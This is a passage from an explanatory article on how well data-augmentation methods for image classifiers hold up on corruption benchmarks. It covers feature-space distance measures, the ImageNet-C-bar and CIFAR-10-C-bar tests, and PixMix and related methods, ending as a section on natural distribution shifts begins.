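Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, the corruption's centre is at (3, 0), and the sampled augmentations are at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2.8, 0.2). Their distances from that centre are 3, 2.24 and 0.28, so the MSD is 0.28. The average augmentation is at (1.27, 0.4), which gives an MMD of 1.78. Adding 97 more augmentations at (0, 0) would raise the MMD to 2.96 but leave the MSD at 0.28.

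The MSD is therefore small if even one sampled augmentation comes close to the corruption. This makes it useful for judging a method like AugMix, which produces varied images and so may sometimes resemble several corruptions even if it doesn't resemble any of them on average.

### Why a few similar pictures are enough

The minimum is a sensible choice only if a network can learn from augmentations that rarely appear in training. To check this, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, varying the share of images with impulse noise, and tested them on impulse noise.

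The MMD grew steadily as the share of pictures with impulse noise fell. If a fraction p of the pictures has impulse noise and the rest have motion blur, the average augmentation lies a fraction 1 − p of the way from the centre of impulse noise to the centre of motion blur. With 10% impulse noise, the MMD is at 90% of its maximum. But the MSD and the networks' error on impulse noise both stayed low until the share was almost zero. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the error stayed low because networks are good at memorising rare examples.

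Accidental overlap between augmentations and test corruptions is hard to rule out. An augmentation that imitates a test corruption in only one of every hundred pictures may still improve the score on that corruption, and someone who looks through a few dozen training pictures could easily miss the resemblance.

### 512 combinations of operations

For their main study, Mintun and colleagues took nine operations from AugMix. Five are geometric (horizontal and vertical shear, horizontal and vertical translation, and rotation). The other four change colours: solarize, posterize, equalize (which evens out the distribution of brightness) and autocontrast (which stretches the range of brightness). They trained a network with each of the 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of these operations, measured its error on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, and calculated the MSD from the combination to each corruption.

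They then compared the two rankings using Spearman rank correlation, where 1 means that the combinations closest to a corruption always had the lowest error on it, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the supplement's results for features from two networks, a WideResNet like the classifiers in the test and a VGG-19, which has a different design.

| Corruption | WideResNet features | VGG-19 features |
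|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 | 0.26 |
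| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

With the WideResNet features, the correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. MMD, by contrast, was usually a poor predictor of the error.

The measure also reflected the resemblances described earlier. Combinations that included solarize were much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur, while the reverse was true of those that included horizontal translation.

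Mintun and colleagues then measured three published methods, which mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions, as expected, and also to glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and so resembles noise in small images. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur. In this test, Mintun and colleagues kept the AutoAugment operations that also appear in the benchmark, to treat identical and similar-looking transforms alike.

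MMD may still be useful as a warning that an augmentation is narrow. Patch Gaussian had a low MMD to the noise corruptions and a high MMD to all the others, so nearly all the images it produces resemble the noise corruptions. AugMix and AutoAugment did not show this pattern. An augmentation that is close to one family of corruptions even on average is unlikely to help much with corruptions outside that family.

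### Training on only the closest augmentations

The 512 combinations differ in many ways besides their distance from the test corruptions. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues kept the operations the same and selected individual transforms by distance. They sampled 100,000 transforms from AugMix and ranked them by closeness to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, giving equal weight to each of the 75 pairs of corruption and severity. They then trained networks without AugMix's consistency loss on only the closest transforms, only the farthest, or a random selection.

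Full AugMix training would use about five million different transforms, but about 1,000 chosen at random worked just as well. When the transforms were those closest to the test corruptions, about 100 were enough to beat full AugMix, and the advantage reached about one percentage point. Training on the farthest transforms did about five points worse.

The small gain from the closest transforms fits the earlier finding that a network needs to see similar pictures only occasionally. Full AugMix already includes those transforms, so using them more often adds little. Mintun and colleagues conclude that it is worth using similar augmentations less often to make room for others that resemble different corruptions.

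The five-point increase in error also puts a rough limit on how much of AugMix's gain resemblance can explain. In the original experiments, AugMix's operations and mixing without the consistency loss gave an error of 13.1% on CIFAR-10-C, against 26.9% for standard training. If using the least similar transforms adds five points, the error rises to about 18%, and more than half of the gain remains. Some of these transforms may still resemble the test corruptions a little, but the estimate suggests that resemblance does not explain all of the gain.

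### A check using batch normalisation

Augmentation might help partly by changing the averages that a network uses to scale its features. Many networks have batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's average value, normally taken from the training images, and divide by its spread. If a feature averages 2 on clean training images but 5 on foggy ones, the layer still subtracts 2, so later layers receive values that are consistently too high.

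Schneider and colleagues corrected this by recalculating the averages and spreads from the corrupted images. They also measured how far each corruption shifted these statistics, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to turn one distribution into another. Larger shifts went with higher error, especially within a family such as noise or blur. This comparison needs no labels, but it only roughly predicts the error on a new corruption. Predictions based on the validation corruption from the same family were typically off by 5 to 15 points.

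Mintun and colleagues applied the same correction using augmented images. They kept the weights of a network with standard training fixed and recalculated its statistics from images altered by each of the 512 combinations. The MSD still predicted the error on most corruptions, though less well than after full training. Part of the benefit of an augmentation that resembles a corruption may therefore come from shifting these statistics towards those of the corrupted images.

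This result partly conflicts with the idea that rare examples are enough. The statistics are averages over all the augmented pictures, so a few that closely resemble a corruption would barely change them. But in the 512 combinations, each included operation appears often, so a combination that produces a close sample may also shift the averages towards those of the corruption. The experiment that varied the share of impulse noise is therefore better evidence about rare examples.

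### Does resemblance cause the improvement?

A correlation between distance and error does not prove that resemblance lowers the error, because variety could affect both. A combination of nine operations produces more kinds of picture than a single operation, so its closest sample will tend to be closer to any given corruption. If variety also improved robustness for some other reason, the MSD would correlate with the error even if resemblance had no effect.

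Yoo and Yoon theorise that training on augmented pictures close to the originals leads to network weights that tolerate small changes. On CIFAR-10, AugMix, PixMix and RandAugment all improved this tolerance on three measures. StyleAug, a style-transfer method that produces no pictures close to the originals, worsened two of the three measures and left the error on CIFAR-10-C almost unchanged. The theory concerns an augmentation's distance from the clean picture, whereas MSD concerns its distance from the corrupted one.

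But tolerance to small changes should help with many corruptions at once, so it doesn't explain why shifted copies help with motion blur while colour changes don't. The subset experiment also supports a direct effect of resemblance, because Mintun and colleagues chose the transforms by distance and the error changed as expected. The farthest transforms may also differ in other ways, such as strength, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Still, the most plausible reading is that both mechanisms contribute.

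### Where MSD fails

The weak correlations show that MSD is unreliable for some corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a change in brightness affects the features differently from one picture to the next, so the average describes the effect poorly. If a transform raised a feature by 1 in half the pictures and lowered it by 1 in the others, its average effect would be zero. Errors on brightness also ranged only from roughly 5% to 7% across combinations, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict. Because the correlation for JPEG compression is weak, MSD is not enough to determine whether posterize helps because it resembles JPEG damage.

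MSD can also miss a resemblance. Blue sample noise, an ImageNet-C-bar corruption, is similar in concept to impulse noise but lies far from it in the feature space. Mintun and colleagues suspect that this is a failure of their measure, perhaps because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. A large distance is therefore weaker evidence that an augmentation and a corruption differ than a small distance is that they are alike.

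The measure also doesn't explain why training on Stylized ImageNet improves the score on ImageNet-C, since its repainted photographs look unlike any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylization mainly changes texture and so helps with corruptions that affect fine detail, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' frequency account.

Switching the feature network from the WideResNet to VGG-19 lowered nearly all the correlations, though the order of the corruptions stayed much the same. The WideResNet's small advantage may come from having the same design as the classifiers in the test. The number of samples also affects the result, because drawing more augmentations can lower the minimum but never raise it. A fair comparison between two methods needs the same feature network and number of samples.

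### Later measures of overlap

Modas and colleagues compare individual pictures rather than averages over pictures. They took 1,000 ImageNet images and made all 75 corrupted versions and 100 augmented versions of each. For every corrupted picture, they found the most similar augmented version of the same image. They measured similarity by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two pictures' feature vectors, and then averaged the smallest distances.

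| Augmentation | Average smallest distance (thousandths) | Median (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 6.4 |
| AugMix without mixing | 20.6 | 3.6 |
| AugMix | 17.5 | 2.6 |
| PRIME without mixing | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| PRIME | 7.7 | 1.6 |

Mixing brought both methods closer to the test corruptions, and PRIME came much closer than AugMix. PRIME also scored better on a ResNet-50, with an mCE of 57.5% against AugMix's 65.3%. Modas and colleagues say the greater similarity may explain the better score.

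They present this similarity as a strength, since a good augmentation should cover many possible corruptions. But the test measures only closeness to ImageNet-C. A thesis about PRIME, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), more carefully describes the distance as a measure of "fitness" for that benchmark and examines breadth of coverage separately. A low distance could come from an augmentation that covers a wide range of corruptions or from one that happens to suit the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

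The features also come from SimCLRv2, a network trained partly to match recoloured and blurred versions of the same image, so they may understate differences in colour and blur. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by training their feature network with only standard augmentation.

Another approach is to measure overlap by its effect on training. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained one network on each corruption and compared it with an ordinary network. Their robustness score, R, is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. For corruptions 1 and 2, the overlapping score is

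O = max{ 0, ½ [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ] }

Network m₁ is trained on corruption 1, m₂ on corruption 2, and m₀ on neither. R₂ is robustness to corruption 2. The first fraction divides the gain in R₂ from training on corruption 1 by the gain from training on corruption 2 itself. If m₀ has an R₂ of 0.5, m₂ has 0.9 and m₁ has 0.7, the fraction is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the second fraction is 0.3, the overlapping score is 0.4.

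The noise corruptions in ImageNet-C overlapped strongly with one another, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped considerably. This seems to conflict with 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, where networks trained on one kind of noise failed on another. Laugros and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, which may explain the difference. If so, the overlap score depends on how the networks are trained as well as on the corruptions.

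This method measures the benefit directly, so it would also detect overlap that a feature network misses. However, scoring the 15 corruptions with two network designs required training 30 networks, which took two weeks on one GPU.

Laugros and colleagues also looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C, and found two. "Border" covers the edges of a picture with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere in the picture. The table gives the CE (lower is better) of ResNet-50s trained in different ways.

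| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other ImageNet-C corruptions | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 73% | 53% | 63% |
| Stylized ImageNet and photographs | 71% | 68% | 56% | 69% |
| AugMix | 66% | 65% | 50% | 63% |
| ANT, 3×3 | 60% | 68% | 58% | 71% |
| DeepAugment | 59% | 63% | 60% | 72% |

All four methods improved the results on ImageNet-C, but only AugMix improved them on the border corruption, and none helped with obstruction. DeepAugment did worst on both, even though its clean accuracy is slightly better than the ordinary network's. The methods gained most on noise, blur and pixelation, which overlap heavily and make up more than half of ImageNet-C. The benchmark's average therefore counts closely related kinds of robustness several times. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), uses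 the overlapping score to select corruptions for new benchmarks.

Researchers can also design augmentations to fill gaps in coverage. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) adds wave patterns to training images to complement common visual augmentations.

The simplest check is to train the same model with and without the suspect augmentations. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, did this for a system that looks for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts in photographs of factory products. For the test, they randomly darkened some photographs and zoomed out on others. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the system rates a random faulty product as more suspicious than a random good one.

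| Training | Clean pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| With brightness and zoom-out augmentation | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without either | 93.2% | 92.5% |

Removing the two augmentations lowered the score by 1.6 points on altered pictures and by 1.7 points on clean ones. With or without them, the system scored less than a point lower on altered pictures than on clean ones, so the augmentations seem to have improved it generally and not just prepared it for the test. Without the scores on clean pictures, the 1.6-point drop could have been mistaken for the size of the unfair advantage. However, the check removes augmentations by name, so others that darken or shrink the product could remain in the training.

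## Testing on corruptions unlike the benchmark's

A distance in feature space can show that an augmentation resembles a test corruption, but not how robust the network would be without that resemblance. To measure that, researchers need a second test with corruptions unlike those in the first. Mintun and colleagues built two such tests, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar, and used them to evaluate networks trained with the best-known augmentations.

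### Choosing ten unlike corruptions

They began with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online. Some warp or blur the picture, while others distort its colours, add noise or cover parts of it. Each has ten severity levels, all mild enough for a person to recognise the subject.

They couldn't simply keep the corruptions farthest from ImageNet-C. Severe corruptions probably lie farther away than mild ones, so that rule would tend to select the hardest images. Every network would then do worse on the new test, whatever its training. To prevent this, they matched the difficulty of the two tests:

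1. For each new corruption, form groups of five severities whose errors spread about as widely as those in ImageNet-C.
2. Combine ten groups, each from a different corruption, into a candidate test set. Keep it only if an ordinary network's average error is within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. Sample 100,000 such candidates and measure how far each one lies from ImageNet-C.
4. Rank the 30 corruptions by how much they contribute to that distance on average, and keep the top ten.
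5. Among the candidates made up of those ten, choose the one whose error is closest to that on ImageNet-C.

The distance in step 3 is

d = E_c [ min_c′ MMD(c, c′) ]

Here c is a new corruption at one severity, c′ is an ImageNet-C corruption at one severity, and MMD is the distance between their average effects on a network's features. Suppose a candidate set has two corruptions, the first at distances of 2 and 6 from two ImageNet-C corruptions and the second at distances of 5 and 7. The smallest distances are 2 and 5, so d is their average, 3.5. Because d uses the smallest distances, a new corruption has to be far from every ImageNet-C corruption to score well.

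The network that supplied the features was trained with only standard augmentation. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before they looked at any augmentation's results, so they did not choose corruptions based on which methods failed on them.

Four of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are kinds of noise: blue sample noise (scattered dark pixels), plasma noise, brown noise and Perlin noise. Two others, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, add wave patterns. The other four are sparkles, inverse sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and caustic refraction, which distorts the picture as rippling water would.

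CIFAR-10-C-bar shares five of these: blue sample noise, brown noise, checkerboard and the two kinds of sparkles. Its other five are circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl distortion, and chromatic aberration, in which a lens fails to line up the colours.

### How much of the gain carries over

The table gives the raw error of ResNet-50 on both tests, as Mintun and colleagues reported it in 2021. The last column is calculated from their figures and is not in their paper. It is the improvement over the ordinary network on ImageNet-C-bar divided by the improvement on ImageNet-C.

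| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet and photographs | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT, 3×3 | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

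For AugMix, the error fell by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 5.3 on ImageNet-C-bar, and 5.3/8.9 is about 60%.

All seven augmented networks had a higher error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while the ordinary network had a slightly lower one. The size of the increase varied widely. AugMix and Patch Gaussian had almost the same error on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix's error was more than four points lower, and Patch Gaussian's was the highest of the seven.

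The share of the gain kept also distinguishes methods whose error rises by the same amount. Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix both have an error 7.3 points higher on the new test than on the benchmark, but Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its gain, while the combination loses less than half.

A method with a high share can still have a high error. AutoAugment has the highest share in the table, but it had gained little to begin with, and its error on ImageNet-C-bar is 7.4 points higher than the combination's. Small gains also make the share unstable. AutoAugment's error on ImageNet-C-bar had a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, and a change of that size would move its share by about ten percentage points, compared with about three for AugMix.

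The figures for ANT, DeepAugment and the combination need more caution than the rest. Mintun and colleagues trained the other networks themselves and averaged five runs, but for these three they tested single models released by the methods' creators, who had used different training settings. Some of the improvement over the ordinary network may come from those settings, which could raise or lower the share.

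They also generated the corrupted images in memory, which avoids the slight JPEG damage in the saved ImageNet-C files. This may help explain why their ordinary ResNet-50 has an error of 58.1% rather than the usual 60.8%. The errors in the table can be compared with one another but not with scores on the saved files.

### Gains on a few corruptions

The averages hide very uneven results. The next table gives the error on each corruption for five of the augmentations. (The paper's appendix swaps the columns for the two kinds of sparkles, so these figures follow its main table.)

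| Corruption | Ordinary | AutoAugment | AugMix | ANT, 3×3 | DeepAugment | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sample noise | 68.6% | 54.8% | 43.2% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 34.9% |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 68.3% | 72.2% | 75.5% | 73.3% | 67.9% |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 43.8% | 46.1% | 56.9% | 53.9% | 49.8% |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 86.5% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
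| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 63.7% | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | 34.5% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 37.2% | 35.2% |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 33.8% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Sparkles | 32.4% | 36.1% | 32.3% | 35.0% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 77.1% | 76.4% | 76.1% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% | 39.8% |

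Every method helped with blue sample noise, and ANT roughly halved the error. No method helped much with inverse sparkles, and the strongest combination gained only 2.4 points. Only AutoAugment did well on the checkerboard. Mintun and colleagues suggest that its geometric operations leave empty areas in the training images, much as the checkerboard hides parts of the test images.

The result on blue sample noise is hard to interpret, because Mintun and colleagues suspect their distance measure misjudged this corruption. If blue sample noise does overlap with ImageNet-C's impulse noise, part of the gain that seems to carry over comes from that similarity.

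To show how much the choice of corruptions matters, the paper also reports results without blue sample noise and the checkerboard. On the remaining eight corruptions, the ordinary network's error is 57.4%. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian barely improve on this, at 57.3% and 57.2%, while AugMix still gains about three points, at 54.3%. Averaging the paper's scores for the same eight corruptions gives about 56% for ANT, 52% for DeepAugment and 50% for the combination.

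Most of the remaining gains come from the two wave patterns. Of DeepAugment's 6.7-point gain over all ten corruptions, about 6.5 points come from blue sample noise, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves. On the other seven, its average error is 49.0%, against 49.3% for the ordinary network. AugMix gains about one point on those seven and the combination about two, while ANT loses more than two. This split understates the methods' robustness, because it removes the corruptions on which they did best. Still, DeepAugment's respectable average does not reflect a broad improvement across the new test.

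The pattern partly fits Yin and colleagues' account of why noise training can do harm at low frequencies. ANT raised the error by 3.5 points on brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. Stylized ImageNet's gains on the wave patterns were among its largest, and Mintun and colleagues take this as a sign that Stylized ImageNet helps mostly with high-frequency corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar has fewer high-frequency corruptions than ImageNet-C.

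They attribute the differences between methods mainly to breadth, because an augmentation that produces many kinds of picture is more likely to produce some that resemble a new corruption. This fits the contrast between AugMix and Patch Gaussian, but it fits Stylized ImageNet less well. They count Stylized ImageNet among the broad methods, yet it kept a smaller share of its gain and has a higher error on the new test than ANT, which trains on noise alone.

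### Is the new test simply harder?

If ImageNet-C-bar were harder for every robust network, the drop in performance would be weak evidence about augmentation. Mintun and colleagues checked this with five released models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation.

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on weakly labelled images | 38.1% | 39.2% |
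| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |

Three of the models did better on the new test, one scored almost the same, and one did about a point worse. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore does not by itself lead to a worse one on ImageNet-C-bar. This supports the view that the augmented networks lost accuracy because the new corruptions look less like their training images.

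One pair in the table resembles the augmentation results, though. Noisy Student, which combines augmentation with a new training procedure, improved EfficientNet-B0 by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only a third as much, 1.2 points, on ImageNet-C-bar. This is only one pair, and released models differ in many ways, but it suggests that the problem may extend to methods that rely only partly on augmentation.

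A pessimistic reading of these results is that augmentations score better on ImageNet-C if they resemble its 15 corruptions, so the scores exaggerate how well a network will cope with others. The results also support an optimistic reading, because ImageNet-C did identify the strongest methods. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix has the lowest error on both tests, and DeepAugment alone has the second lowest. The combination also gained 9.4 points on the new corruptions, more than AugMix, ANT or Patch Gaussian gained on the old ones.

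ImageNet-C was a reasonable guide to which method was best but a poor guide to the size of the improvement, and it could not separate methods with similar scores. Mintun and colleagues are fairly optimistic about augmentation if researchers evaluate it carefully. But they doubt that any single benchmark or average score is enough, since a slightly different choice of corruptions could have changed the results considerably.

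### The same comparison on small images

On CIFAR-10, Mintun and colleagues trained a WideResNet with three augmentations and averaged ten runs. The last column is again simple arithmetic.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

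The three shares rank in the same order as on ImageNet, but all are higher. Patch Gaussian again loses the most. It beats AutoAugment by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10-C but trails it by 2.8 on CIFAR-10-C-bar.

A narrow augmentation can reduce the error on one corruption and increase it on another. Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue sample noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, slightly better than AugMix, but raised the error on chromatic aberration from 42.9% to 59.5%. AugMix lowered the error on chromatic aberration to 19.2%. It also lowered the error on inverse sparkles from 43.3% to 30.3%, so its failure on that corruption in ImageNet does not extend to small images.

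AutoAugment reduced the error on brown noise from 27.2% to 17.5%, while neither AugMix nor Patch Gaussian helped. The version of AutoAugment in these tests still had operations that change contrast. These may have prepared the network for broad changes in light and dark, though nobody has tested that explanation.

### Leaving out one corruption at a time

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training examples and the corruptions are the test examples. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has only 15 test corruptions and some augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so little data, standard practice would be to tune on some corruptions and test on others that are unlike them. ImageNet-C comes with four validation corruptions, but they are too similar to the 15 test corruptions to serve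 this purpose well.

An earlier experiment shows that training on many corruptions can transfer badly to another. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) made 31 corruptions for MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits. They chose 15 for the MNIST-C benchmark, partly by leaving out corruptions on which networks behaved alike.

They took a simple convolutional network already trained on clean digits, fine-tuned it on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption was 91.7%, compared with 90.4% for the network trained only on clean digits. Fine-tuning on all 31 raised the average to 98.0%. The network gained 7.6 points when its training included the test corruption, but only 1.3 when it did not.

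The average conceals large gains and losses. The table shows the extremes among the 15 corruptions in the benchmark.

| Held-out corruption | Clean training | Training on the other 30 | Training on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (shifting the digit) | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% |
| Zigzag lines | 91.8% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Change of scale | 96.0% | 85.4% | 97.5% |
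| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% |

Accuracy on zigzag lines may have improved because the training set included similar corruptions, straight and dotted lines. Training on 30 other corruptions lowered accuracy on the inverted stripe by 16 points. Accuracy on shifted digits improved greatly, but average accuracy on the other 14 benchmark corruptions fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%.

The results may not carry over to photographs, because digits are much simpler and the clean network was already accurate on most of the corruptions. Fine-tuning on a plain mixture of corruptions is also cruder than AugMix or DeepAugment. But the experiment separates learning 31 corruptions at once, which the network did easily, from handling a new one, and a benchmark score can conflate the two.

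### Later methods on both tests

Some later methods carry over much better to ImageNet-C-bar, though others still lose most of their gain. The clearest improvement comes from PixMix. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) designed it around pictures with complex structure, collecting 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network.

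PixMix first applies a simple operation, such as a rotation, to each training picture with probability one half. It then does up to four rounds of mixing, each of which adds or multiplies in either a newly altered copy of the original or one of the collected images. The label stays the same, since a fractal belongs to none of the categories.

Hendrycks and colleagues report mCE for ImageNet-C but raw error for ImageNet-C-bar, so comparing the two gains directly would be misleading. AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C is 78.9%, so ten points of mCE correspond to roughly eight points of raw error. The third column below uses this conversion.

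| Training of ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C | Approximate raw gain on ImageNet-C | Raw error on ImageNet-C-bar | Raw gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2% | – | 61.0% | – |
| AutoAugment | 73.8% | 3.5 points | 58.0% | 3.0 points |
| Stylized ImageNet and photographs | 70.9% | 5.8 points | 57.6% | 3.4 points |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 71.0% | 5.7 points | 56.5% | 4.5 points |
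| Mixup | 72.7% | 4.3 points | 55.0% | 6.0 points |
| EDSR half of DeepAugment | 65.4% | 10.1 points | 54.7% | 6.3 points |
| PixMix | 65.8% | 9.8 points | 44.3% | 16.7 points |

PixMix and EDSR have almost the same error on ImageNet-C, but PixMix's error on ImageNet-C-bar is more than ten points lower. PixMix and Mixup are the only methods in the table that improved more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. PixMix also reduced clean error slightly, from 23.9% to 22.6%.

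PixMix may still not generalise to every corruption. Its largest gains were on concentric sine waves (from 86% to 48%), single-frequency noise (80% to 47%) and plasma noise (77% to 48%). PixMix mixes training images with fractals and with feature visualisations from a network's early layers. The visualisations often consist of repeated stripes and waves, and some of the fractals are colourful swirls. The mixing images may therefore resemble the corruptions in the new test, just as earlier augmentations resembled those in the old one.

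Even so, overlap with those three corruptions cannot explain the whole result. On the other seven, PixMix lowered the average error from about 52% to 43%, about the same improvement as on ImageNet-C. It lowered the error on all ten corruptions, including from 78% to 65% on inverse sparkles.

On small images, PixMix had lower error than AugMix on both tests, but it kept only slightly more of its gain on corruptions unlike the benchmark's. PixMix had an error of 9.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 13.6% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, against 12.4% and 16.4% for AugMix, so both methods' error was about four points higher on CIFAR-10-C-bar. PixMix kept about 76% of its gain there, and AugMix about 71%.

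In 2025, Yoo and Yoon also tested five augmentations on both CIFAR-10 sets. The error rates they report on CIFAR-10-C-bar are implausibly low. PixMix's is about 1%, which is below the 4.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured on clean images. The ranking may still be informative. PixMix came first on both sets, followed by AugMix and RandAugment, while DeepAugment came last and did worse than ordinary training.

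*Suppress and Diversify* reports more recent ImageNet results, with mCE for both tests. Its method modifies the network's filters and is not itself an augmentation. Early in training, it finds the first-stage filters whose outputs change least when the picture is altered, keeps them, and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of those it kept.

| Training of ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar |
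|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| AugMix | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3% | 75.5% |
| Mixup | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Modern training recipe | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| Suppress and Diversify | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 68.1% | 75.4% |

TrivialAugment beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but loses to it on ImageNet-C-bar, possibly because TrivialAugment's brightness and contrast operations, which AugMix leaves out, overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. The new method's results differ even more between the two benchmarks. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raised it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it lowered the mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. On VGG-19, however, the improvement was larger on ImageNet-C-bar, at 3.5 points compared with 1.9 on ImageNet-C.

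Mixup and the modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, both gained more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. The modern recipe also raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%, so part of its gain on both tests probably comes from generally better classification. Mixup's result agrees with the PixMix paper's, so it is less likely to be due to chance in one training run.

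AugMix's gain carried over better here than in the 2021 comparison. It lowered mCE by 4.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar and 3.9 on ImageNet-C, whereas in the earlier test it kept about 60% of its gain when the corruptions changed. The two papers use different units and training settings, and AugMix's mCE of 72.8% is much worse than the usual 65.3%. The share of the gain kept therefore depends on how a team trains and scores the network as well as on the augmentation.

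The main results for some prominent methods don't show whether the gains extend to corruptions unlike the benchmark's. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports more than four points higher accuracy than AugMix on ImageNet-C, and also on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions. Modas and colleagues combined PRIME with DeepAugment and reached an mCE of 51.3% on ImageNet-C, better than the 53.6% of DeepAugment with AugMix. Their main comparison uses only the standard corruptions, although they cite the finding that augmentations do worse on dissimilar corruptions. A score on ImageNet-C-bar would be especially useful for PRIME, because its training images are much closer to ImageNet-C's corruptions than AugMix's are.

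## Testing on real photographs

ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions differ from ImageNet-C's, but software still adds them to existing photographs. A photograph taken out of focus also differs from a typical ImageNet picture in framing, lighting and subject. In 2020, two teams tested whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to natural variation in photographs, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

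### The sceptical case

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings, producing about a billion predictions. The networks included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, such as augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 trained on far more data.

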